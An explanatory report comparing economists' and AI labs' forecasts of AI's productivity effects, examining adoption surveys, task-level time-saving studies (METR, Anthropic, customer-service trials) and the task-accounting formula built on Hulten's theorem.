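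Published forecasts don't always distinguish the share of tasks for which using AI pays from the share for which people actually use it. Cunningham's summary of the IMF forecast calls the 23% an "adoption rate," although it came from a test of what pays. A comparison by the MIT Stone Center puts Acemoglu's 23% and Aghion and Bunel's 50% in the same row as 20%, 40% and 60% from the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues. The center labels the difference, but it is easy to miss. The figures from Korinek and colleagues are "diffusion shares", which measure how often people use AI when they perform a task it affects. In their "substantial" scenario, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030 and people use it 40% of the time on those tasks, so they use AI for 12% of all work.

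Acemoglu does not model adoption separately. In effect, he assumes that within ten years firms will use AI for every task where it is profitable. This generous assumption partly offsets his 23% estimate for the share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable, which looks too low. If AI became profitable for half of exposed tasks and firms used it for half of that work, they would use it for 25% of exposed work, which is close to his figure. His 23% may therefore be a fair estimate of how much exposed work firms will do with AI, even though it is a poor estimate of how much they could profitably do with it.

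### What adoption surveys ask

Surveys of AI use give very different results because they count different things. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reported that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily.

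The Census figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. Larger firms adopt AI sooner, so the share of workers whose firm uses AI is higher than the share of firms that use it. An earlier study that Svanberg and colleagues cite found that fewer than 6% of firms used AI-related technology, but those firms employed 18% of workers. Employees may also use a chatbot that their employer never bought, which would count in Gallup's survey but might not in the Census Bureau's.

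Gallup's 53% includes people who used AI only three or four times in a year. The 16% figure for daily users is more useful for a growth forecast, although a daily user may spend five minutes a day with AI or five hours. If daily users did a quarter of their work with AI and everyone else's use were negligible, about 4% of work would be done with AI. That happens to be what Korinek and colleagues assume for 2030 in their "modest" scenario. The quarter is a guess, since none of these surveys measures how much of their work daily users do with AI.

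McKinsey comes closest to asking whether using AI is profitable. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. The effect could be very small, and a company may not know how much of its profit came from AI. Productivity can also rise without raising profits. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs and competition forces them all to lower their prices, customers benefit but profits may not change.

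### From an adoption curve to yearly effects

The Penn Wharton Budget Model does include a separate term for adoption. Its economists first calculate the total gain from AI once businesses have adopted it everywhere it is profitable. They estimate that 40% of US GDP is exposed to AI and multiply that by the 23%, which gives just under 10% of GDP. They expect this share to grow to about 15% over two decades as exposed industries expand and AI becomes profitable for more tasks. For each year, they then multiply the total gain by the fraction of profitable uses that businesses have adopted by then.

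Only new adoption adds to growth. Suppose AI would raise productivity by 2% at full adoption, and adoption goes from 10% to 15%, 25%, 35% and 40% over four years. AI then adds 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points to growth in those years. The boost is largest when adoption is rising fastest and shrinks as adoption levels off.

To estimate the adoption curve for AI, the economists combined the curves for the personal computer, the internet, cloud computing and the smartphone, counting from the first mass-market version of each. Ten years after that version, between 40% and 50% of workers were typically using the technology, and adoption then slowed. If the AI curve starts with ChatGPT in 2022, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The boost peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032 and halves by the end of the 2030s. The yearly effects add up to 1.5%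 of GDP by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055. A boost of just under 0.04 points lasts, because the industries that gain most from AI also tend to grow faster.

Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarizes the work of Svanberg and colleagues, predicts a similar pattern for a different reason. Firms would first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, and then progress would slow until lower costs or new ways of selling AI made more tasks worth automating.

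The Penn Wharton curve mixes different kinds of adoption. It counts workers who use computers and the internet, everyone employed at a firm that uses cloud computing, and industries where at least 2% of job advertisements mention smartphones. The economists apply the result to the share of profitable tasks that businesses do with AI, which none of those series measures. A worker who starts using AI for one task counts as an adopter long before using it for every profitable task, so the gains could arrive later than the curve suggests.

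The gains could also arrive sooner. The economists' only survey of AI use dates from late 2024, when 26% of workers used generative AI at work. They noted that adoption was somewhat faster than for earlier technologies. Gallup's figure, less than two years later, was 53%. That is already above the level those technologies typically reached after ten years, although Gallup's question covers all AI and counts very occasional use. Daily use of AI is still well below that level. Faster adoption would bring the peak forward and raise the figure for 2035, but it wouldn't increase the eventual gain, which depends on exposure, the feasible share and how much AI saves on each task.

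## How much time or cost AI saves on a task

Estimates of how much AI saves on a task range from below zero to about 80%. Most come from studies that compare how people work with and without AI. The 80% estimate comes from Anthropic, whose researchers had Claude read its own conversations with users and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

Researchers report savings either as a reduction in time or as a rise in output per hour, and the two are easy to confuse. If AI cuts a task from 60 minutes to 30, the time falls by 50% but output per hour rises by 100%. An 80% saving in time means working five times as fast, and a 14% rise in output per hour is a 12% saving in time.

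### The early experiments

Task-level forecasts still rely on a few studies published in 2023. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks suited to their occupations and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. On average, ChatGPT cut the time by 40% and raised quality by 18%.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used data on 5,179 customer support agents who received a GPT-based assistant at different times. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more issues an hour. Novices improved by 34%, while the most skilled agents gained little. A 2024 revision put the average gain at 15%.

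The largest early saving was in coding. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's Codex model, took 71 minutes on average, and the rest took 161. That is a 56% saving, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% because there were so few participants.

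The setting also made a large saving more likely. The programmers earned more for finishing sooner, and timing stopped as soon as their code passed 12 automatic tests, so nobody spent time reviewing it or fitting it into a larger program. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

#### Where Acemoglu's 27% comes from

Acemoglu's figure of 27% is the average of the 40% for writing and the 14% for customer support. This average mixes units, since the 14% is a rise in output per hour rather than a reduction in time, but converting it to time saved only lowers the average to 26%.

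A bigger problem is that the two results measure different things. The 40% is the saving on writing tasks that researchers picked for an experiment with ChatGPT. The 14% is an average over all the support agents' work once they had the assistant, including issues where they ignored it. If a forecast separately estimates how much work people give to AI, it needs the saving on that work alone, so the 14% is probably too low. The 27% also leaves out the improvement in quality.

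Adding the coding experiment would raise the average to 37%. Acemoglu's forecast multiplies its terms, so using the coding result alone would roughly double its estimate of AI's effect on productivity, and using the customer support result alone would roughly halve it.

Later forecasters have used numbers close to his. The Penn Wharton Budget Model builds on his framework. It assumes that current tools save about 25% of labor costs, possibly rising to 40% as they improve, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026).

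### Later trials and field studies

The best-known trial since then, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI made programmers slower. Researchers at METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they planned to do, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

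Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought the reduction was 20%. Economists had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to AI-written code.

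The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and AI slowed the programmers down more on the tasks they knew best. The result is therefore weak evidence about how AI affects people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code. METR (2025) considered the slowdown much less robust than the finding that people misjudge their own speedup.

#### The second METR trial

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect on speed.

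Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part in METR's study. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much larger.

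#### Customer service at Alibaba

Measuring speed alone can mislead, as a newer customer service experiment shows. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI in Action*) randomly gave some of Alibaba's human chat agents an AI assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions. Agents with access to it finished chats sooner and got better ratings, but their customers were just as likely as other agents' customers to come back with the same problem within three days.

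The effects also varied with skill. Chat time fell mainly among agents who had lower ratings before the experiment. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more of their customers came back. The agents handle several chats at once, and the best spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. A forecaster who counted only the time saved would miss this loss of quality.

#### A company that set out to double its output

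The most detailed field evidence from 2026 is on software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into the product. These rose from 21 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

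AI explains only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers' output in the same months to remove company-wide changes. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI had increased output by 46% by April 2026. If developers worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, that would mean about 32% less time on each pull request.

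Developers worked slightly more days, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Their pull requests also got larger, which isn't included in the 46%. The more serious weakness is that developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, but busy, productive people may simply use AI more. Under two stricter statistical methods, the estimated average effect of adoption was 14% and 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate gains that build up over time.

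Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the true effect could be zero. This fits the first METR trial, in which experienced developers worked on large, mature projects.

The company's data also show how a saving in time becomes a smaller saving in cost. By April 2026 it was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If a developer costs $15,000 a month (a made-up figure), 46% more output cuts the time per pull request by 32%, but cuts the cost, including Claude Code, by about 28%.

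The table converts these results to the same unit. It leaves out the Alibaba experiment, which matters more here for its findings on quality.

| Study | People and work | AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers, one coding task | Copilot, 2022 | −56% |
| Noy and Zhang | 453 professionals, writing | ChatGPT | −40% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,179 customer support agents | GPT-based assistant | −12% |
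| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced programmers | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7, early 2025 | +19% |
| METR, returning participants | 10 programmers | Tools from August 2025 on | −18% |
| METR, new participants | 47 programmers | Tools from August 2025 on | −4% |
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company | Cursor and Claude Code, to April 2026 | about −32% |

### How Anthropic gets 80%

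In November 2025, Anthropic published estimates based on 100,000 conversations from Claude's free and paid consumer plans. The method has four steps:

1. Claude reads a conversation and estimates how many hours a competent professional would need for the same work, assuming that the person has the right skills, tools and background information.
2. Claude reads it again and estimates how many minutes the user spent. This includes typing, reading the answers, thinking and reviewing, along with any directly relevant work outside the chat.
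3. The researchers calculate the saving from the two estimates. If a task would take 84 minutes without AI and took 17 minutes with it, the saving is 80%.
4. They match the conversations to O*NET tasks, take the median estimate for each task, and average across tasks according to how many conversations each had.

The medians limit the effect of absurd answers. Claude sometimes estimated that a programming task would take a person years.

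On average, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%. The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly, to about 95% for compiling information from reports. In one extreme case, users took 11 minutes to develop teaching materials that Claude estimated would otherwise take four and a half hours. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 percentage points of extra annual productivity growth starts from these savings.

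#### Testing the estimates

The researchers first tested whether Claude's estimates were consistent. When they reworded the question about how long a task takes without AI, the new answers correlated with the old ones at 0.89 to 0.93. This shows the estimates are stable, but they could still be consistently wrong.

A better test used 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the time they actually spent. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 only the title and description of each task, while the developers who made the original estimates knew the project. The rank correlation in the table measures how well the estimates order tasks from shortest to longest. The log correlation measures how well the estimates track proportional differences, such as one task taking ten times as long as another.

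| Who estimated | Rank correlation | Log correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, after seeing ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for ranking tasks, but by the squared log correlations, the developers' estimates explain about 45% of the variation in actual times and Claude's about 21%.

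Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take without AI and underestimated long ones, and overall it guessed too high more often than too low. Overestimating this time overstates how much time AI saved, so the estimated savings are probably too large for short tasks and too small for long ones.

A more basic limit is that the test measures correlation, which would be just as high if Claude doubled every estimate of the time a task takes without AI, even though the estimated savings would change a lot. The test also covers only software tasks. Nobody checked Claude's estimates of how long users spent with AI, so the 80% figure remains untested.

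#### The same method at METR

METR (2026) applied Anthropic's definition to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff. It used the timing of their messages to measure how long they spent, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The staff appeared to work 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI, saving 33% to 92% of the time.

METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit. It compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones, and GPT-5's were usually higher. Several staff members also estimated their own speedup for a few days, and all their estimates were below the figure from the transcripts.

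### Why the two kinds of evidence disagree

#### People choose tasks that suit AI

People bring Claude only the tasks they expect it to help with. Suppose a paralegal has ten equally long memos to write and uses AI for the three that suit it, saving 80% of the time on each. The transcripts would show an 80% saving, but the total time for all ten memos would fall by only 24%. That is close to Acemoglu's 27%, so the 80% and 27% figures could both be accurate.

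Choice has the opposite effect in trials. When METR's programmers held back the tasks that suited AI best, they lowered the measured saving.

People also take on extra work because AI makes it faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who divides the day between documents, which take an hour each, and pull requests, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour, so the engineer writes more of them. The new mix would have taken three times as long without AI. But AI would have let the engineer finish the old mix only 1.67 times as fast, and under METR's assumptions the value of a day's work rises 2.24 times.

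The threefold gain, which is measured from transcripts, is the least relevant to the economy. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people wouldn't do without AI. One staff member judged that 3.5 of eight pull requests were work they wouldn't have done otherwise. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its estimates for programmers working on OpenAI's Codex, since some of their code might have been too expensive to write without AI.

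Workers also report larger gains in speed than in the value of their work. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

#### Checking happens outside the chat

Anthropic instructs Claude to count relevant work outside the conversation, but Claude has no access to that work. In the earlier example of 84 minutes without AI and 17 with it, another 30 minutes of checking and rewriting would reduce the saving from 80% to 44%.

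Some of that work falls to other people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review became much more common. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there is no clear sign that quality fell. Still, a study that times only the person writing the code would miss the extra reviewing. Counting it would lower the estimated saving in both kinds of evidence, most of all in the transcripts.

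#### A model estimates its own usefulness

In Anthropic's method, Claude estimates how long a task takes both with and without AI, so it is in effect grading its own work. GPT-5 also guessed too high when it judged work done with Claude, so favoritism is probably not the main problem. One reason for the high guesses is that a model may count a task as finished when the user gave up. Claude's success rate on different tasks can therefore be used to correct the estimates further.

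If the 84 minutes in the example should have been 42, the saving would be 60%. Adding the 30 minutes of checking as well would make the task take about 12% longer with AI than without it. These corrections are invented, but fairly ordinary errors like these could turn Anthropic's result into something like METR's first one.

Anthropic's method can also underestimate the savings, because it assumes that the professional already has all the necessary background and leaves out the time needed to find and brief that person. People's own estimates are also unreliable. METR's programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, while participants in the Copilot experiment guessed that it raised their productivity by 35%, far less than the actual increase.

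#### Models have improved

The early experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, so they probably understate the savings from current models. By May 2026, METR reported that coding agents could complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks. Trials that time one task at a time may also miss the benefit of running several agents at once. The METR staff member with the largest estimated speedup usually ran more than two agents in parallel.

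It is harder to say how much model improvements have increased savings in ordinary work. METR's returning programmers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, which is encouraging, but both results are imprecise. A study by He and colleagues found that AI users did not gain significantly more than non-users after any of three major model releases. By the last release, only 36 developers were working without AI, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Anthropic's 80% estimate comes from conversations with models from 2025 or earlier, so it could also be too low for the tasks people now choose to give Claude.

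#### Which figure to use

The right savings estimate depends on how much work the forecaster applies it to. A high estimate may be right for the specific work people hand to AI, provided it accounts for checking the output. For all the work within an exposed O*NET task, Penn Wharton's range of 25% to 40% fits the evidence better than 80%. The upper half of that range seems more realistic for software written with 2026 tools, but the evidence for most other occupations is still thin or old.

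### A trial that could separate the causes

METR lists comparing transcript estimates with a randomized trial as future work. A trial that also separated the other causes would need to cover several occupations, such as paralegals, accountants and programmers. It would also need to take tasks from the employer's normal workload, so that workers couldn't withhold any. Before each task, workers would record whether they would normally use AI for it. The trial would then randomly assign the task to no AI, a model from 2023 or the newest model.

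The clock would run until someone accepted the finished work, and researchers would add the time colleagues spent checking and repairing it. Graders who didn't know which tasks involved AI would rate the quality. Finally, Claude and a competitor's model would estimate the savings from the transcripts alone. The results would allow four comparisons:

- **Choice of tasks:** the saving on tasks workers would normally give to AI, compared with the saving on all tasks.
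- **Checking and rework:** the time spent in the chat, compared with the total time.
- **Errors by the model:** the estimated savings, compared with the measured ones. If Claude were more generous to itself than the competitor was, that would suggest favoritism.
- **Better models:** the saving with the 2023 model, compared with the saving with the newest one.

This design would still miss the extra work people take on because AI makes it easier, since the employer sets the tasks. To measure that, researchers would have to give some workers AI for several months, keep it from others, and compare the value of everything they produced. METR has considered assigning AI by person, but expects more people to refuse and the results to be less precise. Higher pay and shorter trials might persuade more people to take part. METR also expects such trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because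 the extra effort needed to do the same work without it will grow.

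## Adding task-level savings up to the whole economy

Most forecasters multiply their estimates of exposure, the feasible share and the task-level saving to get a figure for the whole economy. Haskel and Corrado call this "task accounting" and describe it as the prevailing method in research on AI and productivity growth. The method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978.

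### Hulten's theorem

Under the theorem, if one part of an economy becomes slightly more productive, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by that gain times the part's share of the economy. If trucking makes up 3% of an economy and becomes 10% more productive, TFP rises by about 0.3%. The same deliveries take about a tenth fewer drivers, trucks and gallons of fuel, and the rest of the economy can use what is freed up.

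The conditions come from a short derivation. Suppose people spend L hours on a task and complete A units an hour, so they complete x = A × L units. Each unit sells for a price p, and the economy's total output is Y.

1. If A rises by 1% and nobody changes jobs, x also rises by 1%.
2. In a competitive market, the price of a unit equals what one more unit adds to the value of output. The extra units therefore add 1% of p × x.
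3. As a fraction of total output, that is 1% times (p × x ÷ Y), and the term in brackets is the task's share of the economy.
4. Some people will then move to other tasks. In a competitive market, an hour of work adds the same value wherever people spend it, so moving a few hours gains about as much in one place as it loses in another.

If AI improves many tasks at once, the forecaster adds up the gains. When industries buy from each other, the forecaster should weight each industry's gain by its total sales divided by GDP, which economists call its Domar weight. Task-level forecasts avoid this complication by weighting each task's gain by the task's share of labor costs.

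The theorem has three conditions that matter for AI:

- The changes have to be small. Step 3 uses the task's share before the change, and step 4 ignores the effect of people moving. Both can be far off if AI makes a task five times as fast.
- Markets have to be competitive. If a monopolist charges three times what its product costs to make, an extra hour of work adds more value there than elsewhere, and it matters where people move.
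- The set of tasks has to stay the same. The sum counts cheaper ways of doing existing work, but no new products or new kinds of jobs.

The derivation also assumes that people find other work for the hours AI saves. If they stay unemployed, output rises by less.

### The working formula

For AI, the theorem becomes a product of four terms:

TFP gain = exposure × feasible share × task-level saving × labor share

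The first two terms give the share of work on which firms use AI. The labor share converts the saving on labor into a saving on total cost.

In Acemoglu's estimate, tasks exposed to AI account for $20 of every $100 of GDP, and AI is worth using on 23% of that, or $4.60. Labor makes up 53.5% of the $4.60, or $2.46, and AI saves 27% of that labor cost, or 66 cents. The economy can therefore produce the same output with 0.66% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.66% over ten years.

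The 0.71% in Acemoglu's April 2024 draft is consistent with the same inputs and a labor share of 0.57, so only the labor share seems to have changed.

#### Tasks that are hard to learn

Acemoglu thinks even this figure may be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. Allowing for these tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53%.

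The adjustment removes a fifth of the gain, equivalent to cutting the average saving from 27% to about 21.5%. For example, this would happen if a quarter of the tasks were hard to learn and AI saved only a fifth as much on those as on the others.

He had already left out the coding experiment with the 56% saving. In an interview for the Goldman Sachs report *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024), he said that its task was "notably simple" and that he didn't expect such savings on open-ended work. That is a sensible reason to exclude a small experiment, but the size of the adjustment for hard tasks is a judgment, because the two experiments he kept don't measure how much AI saves on them.

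#### From TFP to GDP

Converting a TFP gain into a GDP gain requires adding the effect of extra investment. In the standard model, output growth equals TFP growth plus capital's share of income times capital growth. If capital grows as fast as output, output growth equals TFP growth divided by labor's share of income.

Dividing by a labor share of 0.57 turns a TFP gain of 0.53% into a GDP gain of 0.93%, and one of 0.66% into 1.16%. These are the ends of Acemoglu's main range for GDP. The higher figure is about 0.12 percentage points a year, which is what Haskel and Corrado list for him in a comparison of labor productivity forecasts.

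### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel put 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.57 into the same formula and get a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Dividing the ten-year gain by the labor share gives a rise in GDP of about 12%, not far below the 15% that Goldman Sachs expects once firms have widely adopted AI.

The MIT Stone Center lists the two sets of inputs side by side and lets readers try their own. Each estimate is the product of its terms, so multiplying the ratios between corresponding terms gives the ratio between the two estimates. The last column of the table uses logarithms to show what percentage of the gap comes from each term, and these percentages are the same whatever order the terms are compared in.

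| Term | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Feasible share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Task-level saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

The difference in labor share hardly matters and is probably due to timing. Aghion and Bunel wrote in June 2024 and say they kept Acemoglu's value of 0.57, which matches his draft.

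Of Aghion and Bunel's inputs, exposure matters most and is the weakest. The formula uses the share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks. They acknowledge that the study behind their 60% figure doesn't provide this share, and they assume it is about the same as the share the study does provide. If they used Acemoglu's 20% and kept their other inputs, the gain would be 2.3%.

Their 40% saving is the average of all three early experiments, including the coding one. For customer support, they use a 25% gain instead of 14%, because the agents' productivity kept rising for several months after they received the assistant. The higher figure seems reasonable for a ten-year forecast. Like Acemoglu, they mix reductions in time with increases in output per hour, but correcting that would lower their average only to about 39%.

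Aghion and Bunel also report a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, which they get by setting all the inputs to their lowest values and then to their highest. The top of the range is 19 times the bottom, although no single input varies by more than a factor of four. The highest exposure figure, 68%, is for the United Kingdom, so the upper limit combines British exposure with American costs.

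### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 points a year also uses Hulten's theorem, but with much more detailed inputs. The researchers had Claude estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time among their O*NET tasks. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. The researchers multiplied each task's share of working time by the occupation's share of all US wages, then by the productivity gain they estimated from conversations. They assumed no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations.

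Adding up the task-level savings gives about 18% more labor productivity over ten years, which corresponds to 1.08 points a year of total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Software developers account for 19% of the total, or about 0.2 points a year of TFP growth, which is three times what Acemoglu expects from AI across the whole economy.

#### How an 80% saving becomes 1.61

Anthropic measures each gain as the natural logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. If AI cuts a task from 100 minutes to 20, the gain is ln(100/20), or 1.61. In Acemoglu's version of the formula, the same saving would be 0.80.

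| Time saved | Speed compared with no AI | Gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 0.11 |
| 27% | 1.4 times | 0.31 |
| 50% | 2 times | 0.69 |
| 80% | 5 times | 1.61 |
| 95% | 20 times | 3.00 |

The two methods give similar results when savings are small, so switching to logarithms would raise Acemoglu's result by only about 17%. When savings are 80%, using logarithms doubles the estimated gain.

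The logarithm can give an estimated gain of more than 100% of what a task costs because it treats a large improvement as a series of small ones and applies Hulten's theorem to each. This assumes that the task's share of total spending never changes, which is possible only if people buy much more of the task as it gets cheaper.

Suppose a task accounts for 10% of all costs and AI makes it 80% cheaper. If people need only as much of it as before, as with compulsory tax returns, total costs fall by 8% and the economy can produce about 9% more. If people buy five times as much, and so spend the same amount on it as before, output rises by about 17%. Economists call the second case an elasticity of substitution of one.

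Neither case fits every task. Companies may well want five times as much software, but few want five times as many expense reports. The choice between the two cases matters a great deal when savings are as large as the savings Anthropic estimates. With a typical saving of 80%, calculating without logarithms would cut the 1.8 points to about 0.9.

#### No feasible share

Anthropic applies no feasible share either. It assumes that every US worker who does a task found in the data uses AI for it each time and saves as much as Claude's users. Anthropic states the assumption of universal adoption. Multiplying by Acemoglu's 23% would reduce the gain in TFP from 1.08 points a year to about 0.25.

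#### Does the speedup explain the gap?

*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Anthropic's estimate with Acemoglu's and attributes the sixteenfold difference almost entirely to how much AI speeds up each task. The sixteenfold figure is correct for total factor productivity (TFP), but the explanation doesn't account for a large part of the difference.

To split the gap into factors, we need Anthropic's exposure figure, which is the share of US wages paid for the tasks in its data. If the typical saving is 80%, or 1.61 in natural logarithms, a total gain of 18% implies that this share is about 11%.

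| Term | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 20% | 11% (implied) | 0.56 |
| Feasible share | 23% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Time saved | 27% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Counting the saving in logarithms | No | Yes | 2.0 |
| Labor share | 53.5% | 60% | 1.1 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 10.8% | 16 |

The speedup contributes a factor of six. In logarithmic terms, somewhat more than half of that comes from a larger saving, and the rest comes from the way Anthropic counts the saving. If Acemoglu had used Anthropic's speedup and kept his other inputs, he would have found a gain of about 4% over ten years. The missing feasible share more than accounts for the remaining factor of 2.7.

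Adhikari instead says that both estimates cover about 18% to 20% of wages, which makes the claim harder to defend. If exposure is 20%, an 18% gain implies an average time saving of only 59%. The speedup would then contribute a factor of 3.3, less than the 4.3 from the feasible share.

The speedups of 9 to 12 times in Adhikari's comparison don't fit the 1.8 points either, because applied to 18% to 20% of wages they would give 4 to 5 points a year. Adhikari reports about 5 points when the calculation includes tasks that rarely appear in Claude conversations. The exposure figure probably also includes those tasks, which the 1.8-point figure leaves out.

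Adhikari notes that only Acemoglu applies a cost test, and argues that Anthropic's data doesn't need one because people who use Claude for a task have already decided it is worth the trouble. This is a good argument about the conversations in the data, but the calculation extends the saving to everyone else who does the task, including people who tried AI and went back to working without it.

### Letting the models improve

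Acemoglu and Anthropic hold the saving on each task fixed for ten years. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tried to measure how fast that saving grows. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Each worked either without AI or with one of thirteen language models of different ages and sizes. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert rated it at least 5 out of 7.

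With AI, participants earned 81% more base pay per minute, which Merali treats as an 81% rise in speed. Average grades also rose, from 3.3 to 3.9. Merali compared older models with newer ones and found that each year of progress cut task time by about 8%.

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Merali starts with people who work 1.81 times as fast with AI and assumes that the 8% yearly improvement continues. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, they would work 2.75 times as fast, a gain of 175%. The estimate is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or 19.9%, which Merali calls a gain in GDP, although the formula gives the gain in TFP.

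The result is thirty times Acemoglu's. Merali attributes the difference to the larger effect of current models and to their continuing improvement. Together, these explain a factor of only about 2.4:

| Change from Acemoglu's calculation | Factor |
|---|---|
| Dropping the feasible share | 4.3 |
| Using the gain in speed in place of the saving in time | 2.8 |
| Larger initial saving (45% instead of 27%) | 1.7 |
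| Five years of better models (saving rises from 45% to 64%) | 1.4 |
| Labor share of 57% | 1.07 |

The biggest step is dropping the feasible share. Merali justifies it by pointing out that the computing needed to run a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages, but this leaves out the larger costs of integration and checking, as well as slow adoption.

The second step mistakenly uses the 175% increase in speed where the formula needs the share of time saved. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast saves 64% of the time, so the result falls from 19.9% to 7.2%. Using the logarithm of the speedup would give 11.5%, so even this more generous method doesn't justify the published figure.

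Another choice, using year five instead of year ten, makes the estimate too low, because the total gain over a decade depends on how good the models are at the end of it. If the trend continued to year ten, AI would reduce the time tasks take by 76%, and the result would be 8.6% without logarithms or 16% with them.

The trend is uncertain. For tasks that involved several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, newer models cut the time by about 5% a year, and Merali couldn't rule out no effect. Participants used a plain chatbot with little access to tools, so the experiment probably understates what current AI agents can do on such tasks. The experiment also covered three well-paid professions, but the calculation applies the result to every exposed task in the economy.

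#### The four calculations on the same terms

The next table recalculates all four estimates with a feasible share of 50% and without logarithms.

| Calculation | Exposure | Time saved | Labor share | Published TFP gain | Recalculated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% | 1.4% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Anthropic | 11% (implied) | 80% | 60% | 10.8% | 2.7% |
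| Merali | 20% | 64% | 57% | 19.9% | 3.6% |

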